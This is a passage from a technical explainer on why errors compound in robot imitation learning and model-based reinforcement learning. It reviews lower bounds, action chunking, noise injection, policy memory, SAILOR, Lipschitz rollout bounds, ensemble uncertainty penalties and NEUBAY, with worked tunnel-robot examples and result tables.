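A steering angle can take any value in a range, and this changes the problem. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a copy's error can grow exponentially with the horizon even when both the expert and the system look harmless. They define harmless by a strong form of incremental stability. Take any two runs of a system, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. The system is stable in this sense if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

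‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C·ρᵗ·‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σₖ C·ρᵗ⁻ᵏ·‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

where k runs from 1 to t and the double bars give the size of a difference. The left side is the gap between the two runs after t steps. On the right, the first term is what remains of the gap they started with, which shrinks by a factor of ρ per step. The sum adds the effects of every difference in their actions since then, and older differences count for less. The constant C allows a gap to widen for a while before it closes.

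With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, an initial gap of 10 cm shrinks to 3.5 cm after ten steps. Actions that always differ by 1 cm produce a gap of at most 10 cm, the same limit as in the last section's example with a = 0.9.

Both parts of the lower bound concern learners that train only on recordings of the expert. Below, ε is the error a learner can achieve on the expert's states, measured as the size of the difference between the learner's actions and the expert's.

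Error can grow exponentially even in a system that is incrementally stable both without control and with the expert in control. For any training method that produces a "simple" policy, there is such a system in which the error in use is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ·ε, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. A simple policy reacts only to the current state and changes smoothly with it, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. This result covers ordinary behaviour cloning with a smooth network, as well as methods that learn from recorded rewards if they produce simple policies.

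If a system is stable under the expert's control but may be unstable without it, every learner's error is at least a constant times 2ᵀ·ε, up to a fixed ceiling. This includes learners whose policies use memory, randomness or abrupt switches. The proof requires the system's state to have enough dimensions, at least 43 for 100 steps.

If constants are ignored, the factor 1.05ᵀ multiplies an error by about 1,000 after 142 steps, and 2ᵀ does so after ten. The rates 1.05 and 2 come from systems that the researchers built for the proof, so they can't be used to estimate how fast a typical robot's errors grow. Neither part of the result covers DAgger, which obtains new labels from the expert.

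### Why a stable expert can have an unstable copy

A copy's errors can grow even when the expert's system is incrementally stable. Incremental stability limits the gap between two runs when their actions stay close, but a copy's actions may not stay close to the expert's. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out that a copy can act on the expert's stable system as a disturbance that keeps growing. Suppose that under the expert's control a deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step. If the copy's steering error pushes the robot outwards by 0.2 of the current deviation, the deviation instead grows to 1.1 times its size at each step.

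Better training on the same recordings cannot always prevent this, because the recordings may not reveal which response is safe. Simchowitz and colleagues show it with a pair of systems. In one version of their example, each system has two quantities, x and y, and the agent can push on both, with pushes u and v:

| | Next x | Next y | Expert's u | Expert's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.6x |
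| System B | −0.9x + 0.6y + u | 0.2y + v | 0.9x − 0.6y | 0 |

Systems A and B are both stable, whether left alone or controlled by their own experts. In the demonstrations that could teach the imitating policy how to respond here, x is always zero. Both experts then apply u = −0.6y and v = 0, and y shrinks to a fifth of its value at every step, so the recordings don't distinguish A from B.

A smooth copy learns u = −0.6y, but its response to x is a guess, say u = a·x − 0.6y. Each step then multiplies a small error in x by 1.4 + a in system A and by a − 0.9 in system B. Errors shrink in A only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of a meets both conditions, and even the best compromise, a = −0.25, multiplies the size of errors by 1.15 per step, or about 1,000 over 50 steps.

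System A also shows how imitation can do harm. Left alone, the system is stable because a positive x drives y down, and the lower y then pulls x back. The expert cancels the effect of y on x but compensates by correcting x directly. The recordings show the cancellation but not the correction, so the copy learns to remove the stabilizing effect without replacing it.

A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies stable on the actual system. The copy's total error would then be at most a fixed multiple of its action errors, whatever the horizon. In this example, a policy that isn't simple can also avoid the problem by alternating between a = −1.4 and a = 0.9 at each step, because one of the two brings x to zero whichever system the policy runs on. Zhang and colleagues study two more practical remedies, action chunking for stable dynamics and noise injection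 during demonstrations for unstable ones.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Foster and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the learner could in principle match the expert exactly. When it cannot, the mismatch is called misspecification, and more demonstrations do not remove it. A common cause is that the expert has information the learner lacks. If the engineer watches the whole tunnel on overhead cameras while the robot has only its own sensors, she may steer differently in two places that look the same to the robot. According to Foster and colleagues' analysis, if even the best available policy disagrees with the expert on some fraction of steps, the effect of those disagreements can grow with the horizon.

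In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) asked whether this or a shortage of data explains why errors compound. They trained experts that saw a simulator's full state to control a running walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid, then trained copies that saw only the three most recent observations. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, scaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, and divided the copies' shortfall in reward by their average error in predicting the expert's actions. Without compounding, this ratio would have been the same at every horizon. It rose strongly with the horizon for behaviour cloning and less for DAgger, probably because DAgger's copies had learned to recover.

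Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification may be the more fundamental cause, because Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon when the learned policy could represent its expert. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from comparing two studies that also used different training losses. Song and colleagues used squared error, while Foster and colleagues used log loss. The tasks Song and colleagues studied also have continuous actions, so the instability that Simchowitz and colleagues describe may have contributed.

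Song and colleagues' theory gives a clearer account of when missing information compounds. They measure ambiguity as one minus the probability of the most likely state in the agent's belief state. If a policy acts on a state drawn from the correct belief, its shortfall, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most twice the total ambiguity over all steps. An ambiguity of 0.001 at each of 100 steps therefore gives a shortfall of at most 0.2. When the system moves predictably, successive observations narrow the belief, and in the model they analyse the total ambiguity stays small however long the task is. When the system moves at random, old observations lose their value. They construct a case in which the mismatch between expert and copy grows in proportion to the length of the task, up to its maximum, however many past observations the copy can use.

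### Why these results are compatible

The quadratic bound and Foster and colleagues' result both depend on exact agreement between the copy and the expert. This standard is reasonable when the agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as the buttons of an Atari game. It fails for a steering angle, because a copy that steers 3.001 degrees where the expert steered 3 counts as disagreeing. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can come arbitrarily close to a smooth expert and still disagree with it in practically every state. Then ε = 1, and for T = 100 the quadratic bound allows an extra cost of 10,000, which is true but useless because the task can cost at most 100. Rounding every angle to the nearest degree would restore a short list of actions, but the rounding errors could compound.

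Foster and colleagues' walker also had continuous actions, yet the policies trained to imitate it showed no growth in error with the horizon. This is consistent with the lower bound, which is a worst-case result. For each learner of the given type, errors grow exponentially on some system, but that system need not be the walker.

A designer cannot tell from the recordings alone which kind of system the robot has. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a cloned policy on one of their difficult stable systems, its error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in actual runs rose. Over long runs, even random actions did better than the cloned policy, because the system was stable when left alone.

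## Training methods that limit drift without further expert correction

A cloned policy that has learned the wrong response to a deviation repeats that response every time it observes one. DAgger corrects the response with new expert labels in each round of training, but other methods don't need these additional labels. Action chunking makes the policy respond less often, noise injection puts the right response into the original recordings, and a system called SAILOR lets the robot find recoveries through practice.

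### Action chunking

In action chunking, the policy predicts the next several actions from one observation. The robot executes some or all of them open loop, then observes again and predicts the next batch. Training is still behaviour cloning, except that the network learns to match a sequence of the expert's actions instead of a single one. Zhang and colleagues proved that chunking can prevent error from growing exponentially if the system is incrementally stable in open loop.

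Suppose the tunnel robot is on the gutter-shaped floor, where a deviation from the centre line shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step without any steering. The policy's response to a deviation is a guess, and it steers outwards by 0.4 of the deviation. That would be correct on a floor that threw the robot across to the far side by the same amount, but here it adds to the deviation. If the robot observes its position at every step, the deviation grows to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 times its size each step and is about 38 times as large after 20 steps.

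If the robot executes five actions per observation, the policy plans one outward push followed by straight driving, because on the imaginary floor the push would have put the robot back on the line. The push still enlarges the deviation to 1.2 times its size, but the real floor then shrinks it for four steps, to 1.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.49 of its original size. After 20 steps, only 6% of the deviation is left. The policy is as wrong as before, but it makes its mistake at most a quarter as often, and the deviation shrinks between pushes.

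In general, the number of actions the robot executes per observation, ℓ, has to satisfy

ℓ > ln K ÷ ln(1 ÷ ρ)

where ρ is the rate at which the uncontrolled system shrinks a gap between two runs. K depends on how far a gap can widen before it closes and on how strongly the policy reacts to a change in state. Because of the logarithm, fairly short chunks are enough. If the wrong response in the example were ten times as strong, the shortest safe chunk would rise only from two steps to nine.

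With chunks of sufficient length, Zhang and colleagues prove that

J(run) ≤ c·J(demo)

J(demo) is the expected sum of squared differences between the policy's actions and the expert's over a demonstration. J(run) is the corresponding sum when the policy is in control, but it includes differences in state as well as action, and each step contributes at most 1. The constant c does not depend on the horizon, so mistakes add up over a run without amplifying one another.

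The theorem requires the planned actions to come from a policy that would stabilise *some* system, as the outward push would on the imaginary floor, but that system need not resemble the real one. Zhang and colleagues did not enforce this condition in their experiments, and chunking still helped. The robot must also execute the chunk, because a policy that predicts 16 actions and discards all but the first still faces the exponential lower bound from the last section.

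On an unstable floor, chunking increases drift. Suppose a hump multiplies any deviation by 1.2 at each step, and the policy's first action removes nine tenths of the deviation it observes. A robot that observes at every step stays near the line. If it instead drives straight after that first action until its next observation 14 steps later, the remaining tenth grows to 0.1 × 1.2¹³ ≈ 1.07 times the original deviation, and the robot gradually drifts away. Zhang and colleagues found that simple chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, probably because nothing stabilises the runner between the policy's observations.

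### When more frequent observation does harm

A badly learned policy can do worse when it observes more often, because each new observation triggers the same wrong response. Chunking can help such a policy by having it carry out several actions before it responds to a new observation. Control engineers usually advise against long stretches of open-loop control because small disturbances go uncorrected, but that advice applies only if the controller would respond to those disturbances correctly.

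Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a six-dimensional version of Simchowitz and colleagues' difficult stable system. They trained policies on 100 demonstrations of 64 steps each, with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 actions. Every policy matched the demonstrations almost perfectly, with a training error of at most one in a million, so training error alone gave no reason to prefer one over another. In use, however, error grew exponentially for the policy that observed at every step, and longer chunks reduced this growth.

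The researchers then used Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. To rule out other explanations for chunking's success, they took their demonstrations from a trained policy that saw the full state and always chose the same action in the same state, so its actions didn't depend on memory or on information hidden from the learner. With 50 or 100 demonstrations, executing more of each predicted chunk raised the success rate substantially, while predicting a longer chunk had a smaller effect. Very long chunks lowered success again. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of 32 actions lasts about a second and a half, during which the policy makes no new decision.

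The arm in this experiment still had feedback during a chunk. The policy set target positions, and a fast low-level controller measured the arm's position and moved it towards them. This controller makes the system that the policy acts on stable. A robot whose position sensors had failed would not have that protection.

### Disturbing the expert

When the uncontrolled system may be unstable, the lower bound rules out any general remedy that uses only the expert's normal demonstrations, so noise injection changes the demonstrations. At each step, the software adds a small amount of random noise to the expert's command before the robot executes it, but records the original command. The noise moves the robot off course, so the expert's next command is a correction, which is recorded too. Zhang and colleagues combine these recordings with undisturbed ones, in equal parts in their main theorem,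 and train once on the whole set.

The two systems in the last section's table show why disturbing the demonstrations helps. Their experts behave identically while x is zero, but if a push moves x to 1 cm, the expert in system A subtracts 1.4 cm from its command u, while the expert in system B adds 0.9 cm. A single disturbed demonstration can therefore be enough for the learner to identify which response to copy.

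The noise covers the errors a policy is most likely to make because both reach the robot's state through its actions. For small noise of size σ, the recorded states spread out around the expert's path with a covariance of about σ²W, where

W = Σₛ Mₛ·B·Bᵀ·Mₛᵀ

B describes how an action at step s changes the state, and Mₛ describes how the system under the expert's control carries that change forward to the present. Disturbances build up in directions where W has a large eigenvalue, and the data spread furthest there. With random pushes of 1 cm per step, the recordings spread by about 2.3 cm in a direction where 90% of a deviation survives each step, but by only 1 cm where 10% survives. The learner gets less data on the second direction, but it also needs less because errors there soon die out.

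To a first approximation, actions can't move the state in some directions. In a smooth system, an action error that moves the state by ε moves it only about ε² in those directions, which Zhang and colleagues show is small enough to ignore if the policy is accurate in the other directions. This argument doesn't cover outside disturbances. If a passer-by picks up the tunnel robot and turns it round, the robot may be in a state that steering noise never produced.

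Their guarantee for noise injection is

J(run) ≤ c·T·J(mix) ÷ σ²

where J(mix) is the policy's mismatch with the expert on the combined recordings and T is the number of steps. The growth with T is linear instead of exponential. It requires an expert that stabilises the system, and it requires the dynamics and both policies to change smoothly with the state. The noise has to stay below a limit set by that smoothness, but within the limit more noise is better. If J(mix) stays the same, doubling σ divides the bound by four.

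Storing the expert's undisturbed command is very important. In tests on HalfCheetah, noise changed each of six motor commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the disturbed commands ruined performance, while training on the expert's own commands improved it. Undisturbed demonstrations also matter because, when there are many directions to push in, random pushes almost never cancel out, so disturbed recordings may contain hardly any states on the expert's actual path. A policy could match all of these recordings and still steer wrongly on that path. In the HalfCheetah tests, however, the proportion of undisturbed recordings made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

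### Comparison with DAgger and DART

DART, which Michael Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, also adds noise to the expert's actions, but it works in rounds and adjusts the noise to resemble the errors of the latest learned policy. Zhang and colleagues compared their simpler method with DART and DAgger on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, in runs of up to 300 steps. Each method received the same number of demonstrations, which DAgger and DART collected in five equal rounds. The researchers trained five policies per setting and tested each on 100 runs.

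| | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Noise levels σ tested | 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 |
| Share of undisturbed demonstrations | 50% | 50% |
| Result | With enough noise, on a par with DAgger and DART | Reliable, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker Humanoid results to poor runs by DAgger's learned policies and to overly aggressive noise shaping in DART. Noise can also cut Humanoid demonstrations short, because a demonstration ends when the expert falls over. The team chose the highest noise level at which demonstrations still contained 80% of the maximum number of steps.

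These results show that an expert can teach recovery without seeing the learner's mistakes, at least in two simulated tasks where the expert is itself a trained network. A human demonstrator would have to work with controls that repeatedly fail to respond as intended, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform noise may not suit robots doing delicate work. They also don't establish how much repeated rounds with the expert would improve the results.

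### Whether chunking makes up for missing memory

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation for chunking's success. Many robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while the people who demonstrate for them remember much more. An expert is called Markovian if its actions depend only on the current situation, and non-Markovian if they also depend on earlier events.

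Suppose the engineer pauses for ten frames before a tight bend. The frames look alike, and in the recordings nine are followed by more waiting and one by moving off. A policy that sees only the present frame and reproduces those odds will wait ten frames on average, but about one pause in eight will last more than 20. In practice the problem can be worse. Zeng and colleagues found that a policy that repeated a motion once was likely to keep repeating it. A robot that executes ten or more actions at a time can reproduce the whole pause without tracking how long it has waited.

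They tested this on four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting a gear, and completing four chores in a kitchen. The policies saw two frames and predicted 15 actions, and the robot executed between 1 and 15 of them before observing again. With human demonstrations, success in every task was highest when the robot executed an intermediate number of actions between observations. With demonstrations from Markovian experts, which were scripted programs or a policy trained by reinforcement learning, success was highest when the robot observed at or near every step, and it declined almost steadily as the robot executed more actions between observations.

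Human and scripted demonstrations can differ in more than their use of memory, so a third comparison on the table-leg task is the most informative. The researchers added memory-dependent behaviours to the Markovian script, such as pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg. Executing several actions at a time then became advantageous again. Without enough memory, the robot often lined up the leg repeatedly and never inserted it.

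If chunking mainly limited compounding errors, reducing those errors in other ways should have removed the need for it. On the table-leg task, Zeng and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 100 to 1,000. With 100, even the policy that copied the Markovian expert did best when it executed four actions at a time. From 200 upwards, more data changed the best chunk length only slightly. They then ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the expert takes over at the point where a person judges that a run has started to go wrong. Each round added 40 corrections for each of five chunk lengths, and one person marked 1,500 failed runs by hand. The best chunk length became slightly shorter for the policy that copied the Markovian expert and did not change noticeably for the policy that copied the other expert.

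The second HG-DAgger result is weaker evidence than it looks because the corrections for the non-Markovian expert also depended on memory, so they may have reinforced the confusion they were supposed to remove. A test of noise injection was also inconclusive. The noise improved success at some settings without clearly changing the preferred chunk length, but the researchers identify opposing biases in the test.

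### Giving the policy a longer memory

If missing memory is the problem, a policy given more past frames should no longer need long action chunks. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, two-frame policies did best when they executed six actions at a time. With 16 or 20 frames, the best number of actions fell to one or two. The other simulated tasks showed the same shift.

The gain in overall success is less certain. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script that used memory, the best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2% of runs and the best two-frame policy in 90.6%. Each figure comes from 500 runs, so chance alone could plausibly produce a gap that large. In one version of the block-pushing task, longer memory substantially lowered success, possibly because the sparse simulated images made different situations look alike. Extra frames can also mislead a policy, as the previous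 action misled the braking car in the first section.

Zeng and colleagues also tested two tasks on real two-armed robots: tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight plastic bag. They ran each setting 20 times.

| Frames the policy sees | Actions per observation | Success with the pill | Success with the paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
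| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

The best eight-frame policy beat the best two-frame policy by three runs out of 20 with the pill and by one with the paper slip, which is too little to establish a difference. A more convincing result is that, in both tasks, executing eight actions at a time helped the policy with a short memory and hurt the one with a longer memory. Twelve frames were no better than eight, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra data that longer inputs require.

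### What each study isolates

The Tool Hang result conflicts with this account, because chunking helped there even though the expert used no memory. One of the two possible reasons Zeng and colleagues offer is that 50 or 100 demonstrations were too few, which would have made compounding errors unusually large. This fits their finding that a preference for chunks appeared at 100 demonstrations and disappeared with more.

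Their other suggestion is that Zhang and colleagues' expert succeeded only about 70% of the time and that discarding its failures made the remaining demonstrations non-Markovian. This seems less likely, because if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, discarding runs changes which states appear in the data but not which action goes with each state. Nobody has directly tested either suggestion. Doing so would mean repeating the Tool Hang experiment with several hundred demonstrations.

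Zhang and colleagues test stability separately from the expert's memory, which plays no role in their synthetic system or their Tool Hang expert. They show that chunking can limit compounding errors on its own, but not how much of its success with human demonstrations comes from limiting these errors. Zeng and colleagues provide the clearest test of the expert's memory by adding it to an otherwise unchanged script, and they show that it can determine the best chunk length. Their comparison with compounding errors covers only one task, and it does not contradict the theorem, which concerns what can happen on the worst systems.

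The two explanations call for different remedies. A policy trained without examples of recovery needs demonstrations with disturbances added, or action chunks if the system is stable without the policy. If the policy cannot reproduce its expert's pauses, it needs more past frames as input and enough data to learn from them. A robot trained on few human demonstrations may well have both problems, and long chunks can make either one hard to detect.

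### Practising recovery without an expert

SAILOR takes the opposite approach to chunking, observing at every step and trying to respond well to what it observes. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy cloned from demonstrations and adds a search for small corrections to its plans. The search uses a learned model to predict the outcome of a corrected plan and a learned reward to score that outcome.

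At each step, the cloned policy proposes the next eight actions. The program samples 256 sets of changes to them, runs each changed plan through the learned model, and gives it the score

Σₕ γʰ·R(z(t+h)) + γᵏ·V(z(t+k))

where h runs from 0 to k − 1 and k is the length of the plan. Here z is the model's internal description of a predicted state, R is the learned reward, and V estimates the reward still to come after the plan ends. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The program samples again around the changes that scored best and repeats this several times. The robot executes only the first action of the resulting plan, then observes and searches afresh.

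The reward comes from a network trained to give high scores to states from the demonstrations and low scores to states from the robot's own runs, so a plan scores well if it leads back to situations like the expert's. The value estimate, V, comes from five networks, and the program lowers it where their outputs differ.

Training needs the demonstrations and a fixed amount of practice. The robot spends about 20% of that practice running the cloned policy to collect the first data for the model and reward networks. It then practises with the full search while those networks continue to learn from its own runs and the demonstrations. Periodically, the search relabels recent observations with better actions, and the cloned policy is trained on the relabelled data. This resembles DAgger with the search in place of the human expert.

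On 12 simulated robot-arm manipulation tasks, SAILOR outperformed policies cloned from the same demonstrations at every dataset size Jain and colleagues tried. With five to ten times as many demonstrations, cloning often plateaued and did not catch up. This comparison favours SAILOR in one respect, because the cloned policies did not practise on the tasks. A method that did practise, but without a learned model, did not match SAILOR even with five times as much interaction.

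A search this thorough could find plans that score well without doing the task. Jain and colleagues checked for this by using eight times as many samples as in training, and performance did not fall. This suggests that searching harder doesn't cause the problem on familiar tasks, but they didn't test situations missing from both the demonstrations and the practice.

SAILOR removes the need for an expert to label the robot's mistakes, but the robot still has to make those mistakes and observe their results. This takes computing time in a simulator, and in a real tunnel someone would have to retrieve the robot after each failed run and put it back at the start. Once in use, the robot still needs a fresh observation at every step, and between observations its actions depend on the learned model's predictions.

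## Planning with a learned model whose predictions cannot be checked

SAILOR tests its plans in a learned model but executes only one action before observing again, which limits the harm from a bad prediction. A robot whose sensors fail halfway through a tunnel has to plan the rest of the drive in its model and carry out that plan without being able to check the predictions.

To evaluate a plan, the planner gives the model the robot's last known state and the plan's first action, then feeds each prediction back in with the next action. Researchers call such a chain of predictions a rollout. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, a study of four-rotor drones, write out what this does to the model's input. If f̂ is the model, x the true state, x̂ the predicted state and ε the difference between the two, then

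x̂(1) = f̂(x(0), a(0))

x̂(2) = f̂(x(1) − ε(1), a(1))

From the second step on, the model starts from a state that differs from the robot's actual state and adds a new error to the existing one.

### The Lipschitz bound

How much a wrong input matters depends on how strongly the model reacts to small changes. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if it never moves two inputs apart by more than a factor of L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses this constant to limit the error of a long rollout. If a single prediction from a true state is off by at most ε, the error can grow no faster than in the tunnel robot's recursion with L as the amplification and ε as the bias. After H steps, therefore,

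e(H) ≤ ε·(Lᴴ − 1) ÷ (L − 1)

or Hε if L is 1. For models that predict probabilities instead of a single state, the paper measures error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another.

With ε = 1 cm and L = 1.2, the bound is 7.4 cm after five steps and about 11.8 m after 30. The second figure is a worst case, not a forecast. L is the largest stretch anywhere, so a single steep ramp can set it for the whole tunnel. The bound also assumes that every error is as large as possible and in the same direction, whereas real errors partly cancel. The bound can become useless where objects touch. A wheel that just catches a kerb ends up somewhere quite different from one that just clears it, so L is enormous there even if most predictions near the kerb are good.

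The bound can also be too low in practice. Designers estimate ε on recorded data, but the proof assumes it holds at every state along the plan, including states that are not in the data.

One remedy, described in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is to constrain the network so that L stays small. This works only if the real system also stretches differences only slightly. A model that cannot stretch differences by more than 1.05 per step cannot reproduce a floor that stretches them by 1.2, so its errors grow more slowly but start out larger. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Misra and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a model that predicts the state after a sequence of actions without feeding its own output back in. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) estimates how much model error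 will build up from each state and plans further ahead only where that estimate is low.

### How a planner exploits its model

Errors would compound even if the robot had only one plan to evaluate. A planner adds another problem because it compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. Suppose it compares 500 equally good plans, and the model's error on each is random, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 point. The predictions are right on average, but the planner picks the plan whose value the model overestimates most, by about 3 points.

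In practice, errors are larger for some plans than for others, which makes this worse. If ten of the 500 plans cross ground that the model has never seen, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the model will overestimate the best-looking of those ten by about 15 points on average. The planner will choose one of the ten about 99% of the time, although they are no better than the other 490.

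Model exploitation occurs when a planner selects a plan because of an error in the learned model's predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes planners that assign high value to plans that could never succeed, a failure that earlier researchers named "hallucinating value". *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position, the model may predict a clear path, and the planner may select that path because of that prediction.

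An agent with feedback discovers its model's mistakes once it starts to act. The problem is harder in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test actions in the environment. If its policy learns to exploit an error in the model during training, the error goes undetected until the policy is deployed.

### Ensembles and the penalty on uncertainty

To avoid exploitation, the planner needs some indication of where the model's predictions are unreliable. The usual method is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights. Their predictions nearly agree where data are plentiful but scatter where there are none, because nothing there forces them to agree. The standard deviation of the predictions, u, therefore serves as a measure of the model's uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement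 Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a two-armed slot machine. The training data contained pulls of only one arm, and the ensemble's estimates for the other arm were about ten times as spread out as those for the recorded arm.

Most ways of using an ensemble go back to four methods from 2018 to 2020. PETS (Chua et al., 2018) runs each plan through the ensemble many times and scores it by the average result. A plan that scores very well under one network but poorly under the others therefore gets a mediocre score overall.

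How far rollouts spread apart depends on whether each one keeps the same network throughout or switches at every step. Suppose each network's predictions of the robot's movement are off by about 1 cm per step, with some networks always predicting too much movement and others too little. Rollouts that keep one network end up about 25 cm off in different directions after 25 steps, because each network's bias adds up. If they switch networks at random, the biases partly cancel and the rollouts differ by only about 5 cm, so the planner would underestimate how uncertain its predictions are.

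MBPO (Janner et al., 2019) keeps rollouts short. Each rollout starts from a state the agent actually visited, so accumulated error resets to zero. MBPO then runs the model for a few steps and trains the policy on these imagined steps together with real data. *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller et al., 2026) summarises the theory behind MBPO as bounding the gap between predicted and true reward by an amount that grows with the square of the horizon.

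In 2020, MOPO (Yu and colleagues) and MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues) adapted this approach to fixed recordings by adding pessimism. MOPO replaces the predicted reward r at each step with

r − λu

where λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. MOReL draws a sharp line instead. If the networks disagree by more than a threshold, the imagined run ends there with a large penalty.

Suppose the tunnel robot can reach the exit along a dry lane or a wet one, each ten steps long. On the dry lane, the model predicts 1 point per step, and u is 0.1 on every step. On the wet lane, it predicts 1.3 points per step. Five of the wet lane's steps cross a puddle that hardly appears in the recordings, so u is 0.9 on those steps and 0.1 on the rest.

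| | Predicted reward | Total u | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry lane | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Wet lane | 13 | 5 | 10.5 | 8 |

The robot takes the wet lane if λ is below 0.75 and the dry lane if it is above. Without a penalty, it would always take the wet lane, even if the extra 3 points the model predicts there were an error.

If the total penalty on each plan is at least as large as the model's error about that plan, a plan's penalised score never exceeds its true value. The condition also guarantees that the chosen plan's true value falls short of any alternative's by at most twice the alternative's penalty. If λ = 1 meets this condition, the robot's choice is at most 2 points worse than the dry lane, whatever effect the puddle has. It could be up to 10 points worse than the wet lane, so the guarantee is strong only in comparison with familiar plans.

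Later work has mostly refined the penalty. VIPO, a 2025 method, penalises inconsistent value estimates. Ni and colleagues list average scores of 83.6 for VIPO and 70.3 for MOPO on the twelve walking and running datasets of D4RL, a standard benchmark on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

### The case against pessimism

A robot that always avoids the puddle never finds out whether the wet lane was better. In a paper first released in December 2025, Ni and colleagues drop the penalty and train the agent to maximise its average reward over an ensemble of 100 networks, a method they call NEUBAY. Each network represents one way the world might be. The agent keeps a record of past states and rewards, so once deployed it can work out which of these worlds it is in.

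Suppose the slot machine's known arm pays out half the time and the agent has 100 pulls. Trying the unknown arm ten times loses about 3 payouts if that arm pays out 20% of the time, while never trying it loses 30 if it pays out 80% of the time. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, the agent without a penalty did slightly worse than the pessimistic one when the unknown arm was bad and much better when it was good.

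This argument assumes that the agent can observe its rewards. Without those observations, it would learn nothing from the ten trial pulls, so it could not make up for a bad gamble by switching back.

Dropping the penalty also removes the protection against exploitation during training, and Ni and colleagues found that long rollouts could replace it. The learner judges an action much as SAILOR scores a plan, by the imagined rewards over H steps plus an estimate Q of everything that follows:

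r(1) + γr(2) + … + γᴴ⁻¹r(H) + γᴴQ

The learned value estimate Q tends to be too high, because training repeatedly selects the actions with the highest Q. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a five-step rollout keeps 95% of the error in Q, while a 200-step rollout keeps only 13%. Short rollouts therefore limit the model's errors but rely more on Q, which may be less accurate than the model.

Long rollouts are usable only if the model remains reliable throughout. NEUBAY stops a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings, so each rollout continues only while its predicted states resemble the recorded data. The networks also use layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals to a fixed overall size. This limits how far one prediction can move the state to √k·‖W‖, where k is the number of those signals and ‖W‖ is the size of the final layer's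 weights. After H steps, the predicted state can be at most H√k·‖W‖ from where it started, so the limit grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially. A model can stay within this limit and still be wrong. In a test on one dataset, though, predictions without layer normalisation diverged after about ten steps, while predictions with it stayed within bounds.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method that uses a model |
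|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit, robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze, navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY achieved the highest average score so far on seven of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin, but pessimistic methods have the highest average on all four benchmarks. NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the data. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets of poor behaviour and on five of the seven that showed fairly good behaviour in a moderate range of situations. It was among the best on only three of the 15 that showed decent behaviour in a narrow range. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score on one narrow dataset of a hopping robot from 54.2 to 105.8, but penalties did not help on every narrow dataset,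 and in AntMaze they made the results worse.

The rollouts were far longer than usual. In 21 of the 23 tasks that last up to 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When the researchers lowered the cut-off so that rollouts stopped once their uncertainty reached that of the most uncertain tenth of the recorded situations, the D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the value estimates became far too high. Replacing the 100 networks with five lowered the average from 80.1 to 65.9.

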